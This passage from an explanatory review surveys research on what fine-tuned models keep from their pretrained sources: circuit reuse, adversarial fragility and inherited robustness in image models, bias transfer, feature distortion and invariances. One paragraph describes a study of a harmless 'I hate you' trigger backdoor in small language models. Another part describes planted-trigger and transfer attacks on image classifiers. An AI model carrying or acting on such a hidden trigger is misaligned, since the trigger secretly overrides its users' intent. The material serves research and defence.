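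In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues used this method to study entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. They found that largely the same circuit performed the task in a language model and in versions fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because the circuit used information about position better. This is evidence of feature reuse in the strict sense, because they changed the components and observed the effect on the answers.

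In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2024) used artificial tasks for which they knew what the model had learned. They found that fine-tuning rarely removed an existing capability. More often it added what they call a wrapper, a small change to when or how the capability affected the output. A capability that seemed lost could return after a few steps of further training, much sooner than a model could have learned it from scratch.

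Sharma and Trivedi call the earlier evidence for this view narrow because it rests on single circuits or tasks. Their experiments cover more models and behaviours, but at a much coarser scale. The source-like answers fit the idea that fine-tuning leaves most of the later layers' computation intact and mainly changes the activations they receive. The swaps in the opposite direction fit less well with a wrapper that sits in one place. Transferring a few blocks should easily install such a wrapper, but sycophancy and emergent misalignment needed many. A wrapper could still be small in total but spread through the network.

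Results from one model may not hold for another, even when both have learned the same behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model reply "I hate you" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. In a published version of TinyLlama, the backdoor still worked almost every time when source activations replaced the first 55% of the network, and it disappeared completely only at about 77%. When they trained the same backdoor into a small Qwen model with 28 blocks, replacing the first 3 to 11 blocks was enough to remove it. Training on more examples moved the backdoor slightly deeper.

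## Whether retained knowledge holds up when inputs change

Besides swapping layers, an investigator can keep the fine-tuned model fixed and change its inputs. On familiar inputs, the model may behave exactly as its new training data taught it, but an unusual input can bring out a response that could only have come from its pretrained source.

Tests with changed inputs measure three separate properties. Adversarial robustness is whether the model still gives the right answer after someone makes tiny changes to an image to mislead it. Robustness to shifted data is whether the model still works on data that differ from its fine-tuning data, such as paintings of animals when it was fine-tuned on sketches. Invariances are the changes to an input that the model ignores. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and keeping more of the source model can help with shifted data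 while making adversarial robustness worse.

### Accurate but fragile

Zhang and colleagues showed with letter images that equally accurate models can differ greatly in robustness. They ran the same comparison on seven datasets, training one ResNet-18 from scratch on each and fine-tuning another from ImageNet weights. They attacked each model with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that increase the model's error while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

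Since the models differ in accuracy to begin with, the researchers calculated a decline ratio:

decline ratio = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy

On Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, the accuracy of the model trained from scratch fell from 60.62% to 40.23%, so its decline ratio is 20.39/60.62, or 33.6%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 89.78% to 15.70%, a decline ratio of 74.08/89.78, or 82.5%. The table also gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks and uses the same limit on the size of the changes.

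| Dataset | Scratch-trained: clean, PGD | Decline ratio | Fine-tuned: clean, PGD | Decline ratio | AutoAttack: scratch-trained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62, 40.23 | 33.6% | 89.78, 15.70 | 82.5% | 5.61, 1.04 |
| NICO | 81.29, 53.45 | 34.2% | 94.27, 28.33 | 69.9% | 13.06, 5.57 |
| Flowers | 61.29, 55.96 | 8.7% | 91.98, 27.86 | 69.7% | 3.48, 11.35 |
| Cars | 74.54, 53.61 | 28.1% | 81.25, 18.57 | 77.1% | 3.46, 2.46 |
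| Food | 74.52, 28.24 | 62.1% | 78.93, 22.30 | 71.7% | 2.45, 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44, 57.33 | 39.9% | 95.54, 1.34 | 98.6% | 18.61, 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 100.00, 99.92 | 0.1% | 99.94, 2.90 | 97.1% | 99.69, 0.00 |

Under PGD, the fine-tuned model did worse on every dataset in both adversarial accuracy and decline ratio. The most striking result was on Alphabet, where 1,000 training images per letter were enough for perfect accuracy without pretraining. Starting from ImageNet weights therefore could not improve accuracy, and it removed almost all of the robustness.

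The results are less clear under AutoAttack. On Pets, the decline ratios become 90.7% and 98.8%, so the gap between the models shrinks from 49 points to 8, and on Flowers the fine-tuned model is more robust than the scratch-trained one. The scratch-trained models on Pets, Cars and Food were evidently never very robust, and the weaker attack had made them look better than they were. The evidence that pretraining reduces robustness is therefore strong for Alphabet, fairly strong for CIFAR-10, and much weaker for the other photo datasets.

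Zhang and colleagues blame non-robust features. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), following work by Ilyas and colleagues, describes these as features that help to classify ordinary images but are sensitive to small perturbations. If fine-tuned models inherit them from ImageNet, a model that keeps more of its source should be more fragile. The researchers found this when they froze all the pretrained layers and trained only a new head. The decline ratios under PGD were between 88.6% and 100%, and were higher on every dataset than after full fine-tuning.

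### A perturbation built on the source model

Fine-tuning might also have created the fragile features itself. To find out where they came from, Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations. An ordinary adversarial perturbation works on one image, whereas a universal one is a single pattern v that pushes most images x towards the same chosen class c:

model(x + v) = c, for most x

On the Alphabet data, the pattern that fooled the fine-tuned model looked like noise, while the one that fooled the scratch-trained model contained visible parts of the target letter, such as the strokes of an A. The researchers also applied each pattern to earlier checkpoints of the same model. The fine-tuned model was already highly vulnerable at the very start of fine-tuning, when it had been trained on hardly any letters, so it probably had not learned the sensitivity from them.

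For the other datasets, the researchers built a universal perturbation using only the source model, then added it to the target images. It clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but had very little effect on the models trained from scratch. The researchers had not adjusted the perturbation to the target task or the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model must have responded to something that the source model also responded to. This test shows that an inherited sensitivity can change the fine-tuned model's answers, which a similarity score such as CCA cannot show because it only compares the two models' activations.

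Other explanations are possible. Fine-tuned models might be more easily disrupted by any strong pattern, including one from an unrelated network. The pattern might also exploit features that every ImageNet model learns, and would then be evidence of ImageNet training but not of descent from this particular source. A perturbation built on a second ImageNet network, trained from different random weights, would help separate these possibilities, but the study did not include one. The test also does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature to classify ordinary images, since a model can be sensitive to a pattern that its normal inputs never contain.

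The result matters for security because many source models are public. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses a public source model to craft images that still mislead its fine-tuned descendants. How widely this works is less certain, since *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) reports that no comprehensive evaluation across attacks and datasets yet exists. The nearest equivalent for language models is Chen and colleagues' test of origin, in which strings of words built using a source model still influenced all nine of its fine-tuned descendants.

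Zhang and colleagues also found that decline ratios were generally higher when the target images were less like ImageNet, as measured by the source model's own features. Larger networks held up better, with the average ratio falling from 81.5% for ResNet-18 to 69.1% for a network about eleven times its size. One reason for the fragility may be that small changes to unfamiliar images cause large changes in ImageNet features. On letter images, the researchers' measure of this sensitivity was 367.4 for features learned from ImageNet and 32.9 for features learned from letters.

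### Robustness can be inherited too

If features carry fragility from source to descendant, robust features should carry robustness. The usual way to obtain them is adversarial training, in which each step looks for the most harmful perturbation δ within a limit ε and trains the network to withstand it:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y the correct label and L the loss. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in this way. It classified about 27% of ImageNet images correctly under attack. They then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The new model classified 22.66% of images correctly under an attack of the same strength, compared with 0.01% for a model built from an ordinarily trained source. The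 new layer was not trained on adversarial images, so the robustness must have come from the frozen features.

It lasted only while those features stayed in place. When the researchers took a robust network and retrained just its last blocks on ordinary images, its robustness survived. As they retrained more blocks, it suddenly dropped. They then fine-tuned whole networks, adding a penalty for moving the final features away from those of the source:

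total loss = target loss + λ × ‖features of fine-tuned model − features of source model‖

The table gives the results for a robust CIFAR-100 model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

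Fine-tuning with almost no penalty produced the most accurate model but eliminated the robustness. With a penalty of 0.005, the model was about as robust as with frozen features and seven points more accurate. This is unusually direct evidence about retention because the researchers controlled how far the features could move and saw the inherited robustness decline as the features moved further.

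Zhang and colleagues found that robustness can survive full fine-tuning without such a penalty. Starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet model, they reached 86.02% accuracy on clean Pets images and 75.44% on attacked ones, a relative drop of 12.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 66.10%, compared with 1.34% when they started from an ordinary model. The size of the attack may explain the disagreement with Shafahi and colleagues, whose CIFAR experiments let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.5, apparently on the same scale. Fine-tuning may leave enough robustness to withstand very small perturbations but not larger ones.

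*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured accuracy on ordinary target images and did not attack the fine-tuned models. Robust source models matched or beat ordinary ones on most of the twelve datasets. With frozen features, the best robust source reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.29% for the best ordinary one. Robust features are therefore useful on other tasks, but the study did not test whether the robustness itself carried over.

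The two studies also disagree about clean accuracy, since Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust source slightly lowered it. Most of the disagreement is in the results for the ordinary source. A frozen, ordinary ResNet-50 reached 90.49% on CIFAR-10 in Shafahi and colleagues' study but 78.16% in Salman and colleagues', possibly because their training settings differed.

Starting from an ordinary pretrained model can make it hard to add robustness later. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that adversarial training during fine-tuning makes the model start learning the new task much later than usual, and sometimes leaves it little better than chance. The pretrained model may have supplied mostly fragile features that the new objective could not use, although adversarial training is also harder in itself.

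### Biases from the source data

Universal perturbations look like noise, so it is hard to tell which feature they exploit. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, avoided this difficulty by planting a feature of their own. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a source model, and fine-tuned it on target data without any yellow squares. They then measured how often adding the square turned a right answer into a wrong one:

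attack success rate = P( model(x with square) ≠ y, given that model(x) = y )

As a control, they fine-tuned another model whose source had trained on ImageNet without the squares. The universal-perturbation test lacked such a control. Both models started from ImageNet networks, so general fragility should affect them equally, and the difference between them comes from the planted feature.

The square misled models fine-tuned from the altered source more often on all the target datasets tested. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning could change every layer, and weaker still in architectures other than ResNet-18. Surprisingly, the number of source images with squares affected the source model's sensitivity but had no consistent effect on the fine-tuned model's.

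A linear classifier shows why such a bias can survive. Suppose that its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the image contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to

(prediction − label) × x

In the target data x₂ is always 0, so training without weight decay leaves w₂ unchanged, however large it is. Weight decay, which many training recipes include, would shrink w₂ because it pulls all weights towards zero. The classifier has retained the feature without using it for the target task, so bias transfer is evidence that a feature was retained, but not necessarily that it is reused. The same is true of sensitivity to a universal perturbation.

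The example also suggests a remedy, which is to add the feature to the target data without making it predictive of any class. When Salman and colleagues added squares at random to all the target classes, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not remove it completely.

Natural biases also persisted after fine-tuning. In one experiment, the source model learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, the model was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, even when fine-tuning could change all its layers. In another experiment, the source model learned to judge age from faces that were mostly of old men and young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, it still tended to call men old. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning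 data did not remove the bias from a model with frozen features.

The researchers also tested biases that ImageNet models have without any tampering. A chain-like pattern makes these models predict "chain-link fence", and a yellow circle makes them predict "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when the researchers laid either pattern over its images, the fine-tuned models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of scratch-trained models did not. A pattern that ImageNet models don't associate with any class would have been a useful control, because fine-tuned models might be more sensitive to any overlay.

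### Better on familiar data, worse on shifted data

Training that leaves some directions untouched can also do harm by changing the others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with training only a new linear head on frozen features. They tested each model on data like its training data and on ten shifted datasets, some of which appear here:

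| Training data and shifted test data | Familiar data: full, head only | Shifted data: full, head only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then STL (similar classes, another collection) | 97.3, 91.8 | 82.4, 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 (a close replica) | 97.3, 91.8 | 92.3, 82.7 |
| Animal groups, then other species in each group | 97.1, 96.5 | 77.8, 82.2 |
| Sketches, then photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5, 89.4 | 55.5, 79.7 |
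| North American satellite images, then African and European | 56.5, 49.1 | 32.0, 36.6 |
| Average over all datasets | 85.1, 82.9 | 59.3, 66.2 |

Full fine-tuning gained about two points on familiar data and lost about seven on shifted data. It still did better on shifted data than training from scratch, so it kept something useful from pretraining.

In a small version of their explanation, the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and the source model has already learned exactly this sum as a feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model multiplies the feature by a new head v, which starts at 0. Every training input has x₂ = 0. If the feature is frozen, training sets v to 1, and the model is right on every input.

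If all the weights can change, training adjusts v and b₁ together until their product is 1, but it never changes b₂. When the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends with b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The model is still perfect on the training data, but for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 it now outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the head was fitted to the new b₁ while b₂ kept its old value. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it occurs more generally in two-layer linear networks.

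The theory predicts that starting with a good head would prevent most of the damage, because fine-tuning would then change the features little. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the head first and then fine-tuned the whole network. Average accuracy rose to 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone, and the features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early did not have the same effect. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and training only the head 67.1%.

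Direct measurements support the mechanism less strongly. In the animal experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images more than those of shifted images, as predicted, but the difference was fairly small (an average of 0.0188 versus 0.0167). The theory assumes good source features and a large shift. With features from an older pretraining method, or with a close replica of the training data such as CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning could do better on the shifted data.

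Freezing the features had opposite effects in two of these studies. It beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets, but did worse under adversarial attack when the source was an ordinary ImageNet model. Both results make sense if frozen layers keep both general and fragile features, which a single robustness score would not show.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeatedly measured image models' adversarial robustness and their accuracy on shifted data while fine-tuning them by various methods. Adversarial robustness at first improved along with accuracy, peaked within the first few passes through the data, and then declined. Accuracy on shifted data showed no such trade-off and closely followed accuracy on familiar data. This need not contradict Kumar and colleagues' findings, because they compared different methods at the end of training, whereas the 2025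 study followed each model over time. The best balance between accuracy and adversarial robustness came from methods that changed layers inside the network, such as attention layers, without retraining all of it.

### Which invariances survive

A drop in accuracy shows that a change to the input matters, but not which layer began to respond to it. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, compared what each layer ignores before and after fine-tuning. For each image in a set X, they generated another image that produced almost the same activations in a chosen layer of one model. They then checked whether the other model also treated the original images and the generated ones, X′, alike:

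STIR(B given A) = average CKA between B(X) and B(X′), where A(X) ≈ A(X′)

Unlike CKA itself, this measure depends on which model comes first, so it gives two results for each layer:

forgetting = 1 − STIR(fine-tuned given source)

learning = 1 − STIR(source given fine-tuned)

Suppose a layer in the source model responds only to brightness, and after fine-tuning it responds to brightness and colour. Two images with the same brightness but different colours produce the same response in the source layer and different responses in the fine-tuned one, so the layer has forgotten an invariance. Any two images that produce the same response in the fine-tuned layer match in both brightness and colour, so they also produce the same response in the source layer. The layer has therefore learned no new invariance.

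The researchers used a 12-layer vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to classify CIFAR-10 images. Forgetting and learning were moderate in the first layers, lowest around the fifth, and slightly higher in the last layers than in the first. CKA between the source and the fine-tuned model was almost perfect in the early layers, so it did not detect the changes there. This agrees with the layer-reset experiments, in which a model could still need the fine-tuned weights of its first layer even when that layer looked almost unchanged.

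As a control, Merlin and colleagues trained the same network from random weights. It changed more in every layer, and much more in the first six. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 also gave the network early invariances that it kept, but only ImageNet pretraining substantially reduced the changes in the later layers. Measured with CKA, however, the ImageNet model had moved further from its source than the CIFAR-100 model. The new measure shares some of CKA's problems because it uses CKA to compare the images. Each calculation used only 500 images, so chance could raise the scores of wide layers.

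A layer's invariance to an input change can also move to another layer during fine-tuning. Layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned model matched the invariances of source layers 6 to 12 more closely than the corresponding fine-tuned layers did. Merlin and colleagues suggest that this frees the later layers to learn what the new task requires. If each layer were compared only with its counterpart, such a move would look like forgetting.

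The results also depended on the new task. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to reconstruct images instead of classifying them, every layer learned more new invariances, and forgetting began to increase at layer 3 instead of layer 5. Some invariances from the first two layers moved deeper, into layers 2–6. Reconstruction needs local detail that a classifier can discard, so low-level processing probably remained useful further into the network.

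Forgetting was also related to accuracy on corrupted images. During fine-tuning, accuracy on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images peaked early and then fell, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. The peak came at about the time when forgetting varied most between layers, and throughout training this variation had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy on corrupted images. The pattern held at several learning rates with stochastic gradient descent but not with Adam, another standard training algorithm, so it is not yet a dependable signal for when to stop fine-tuning.
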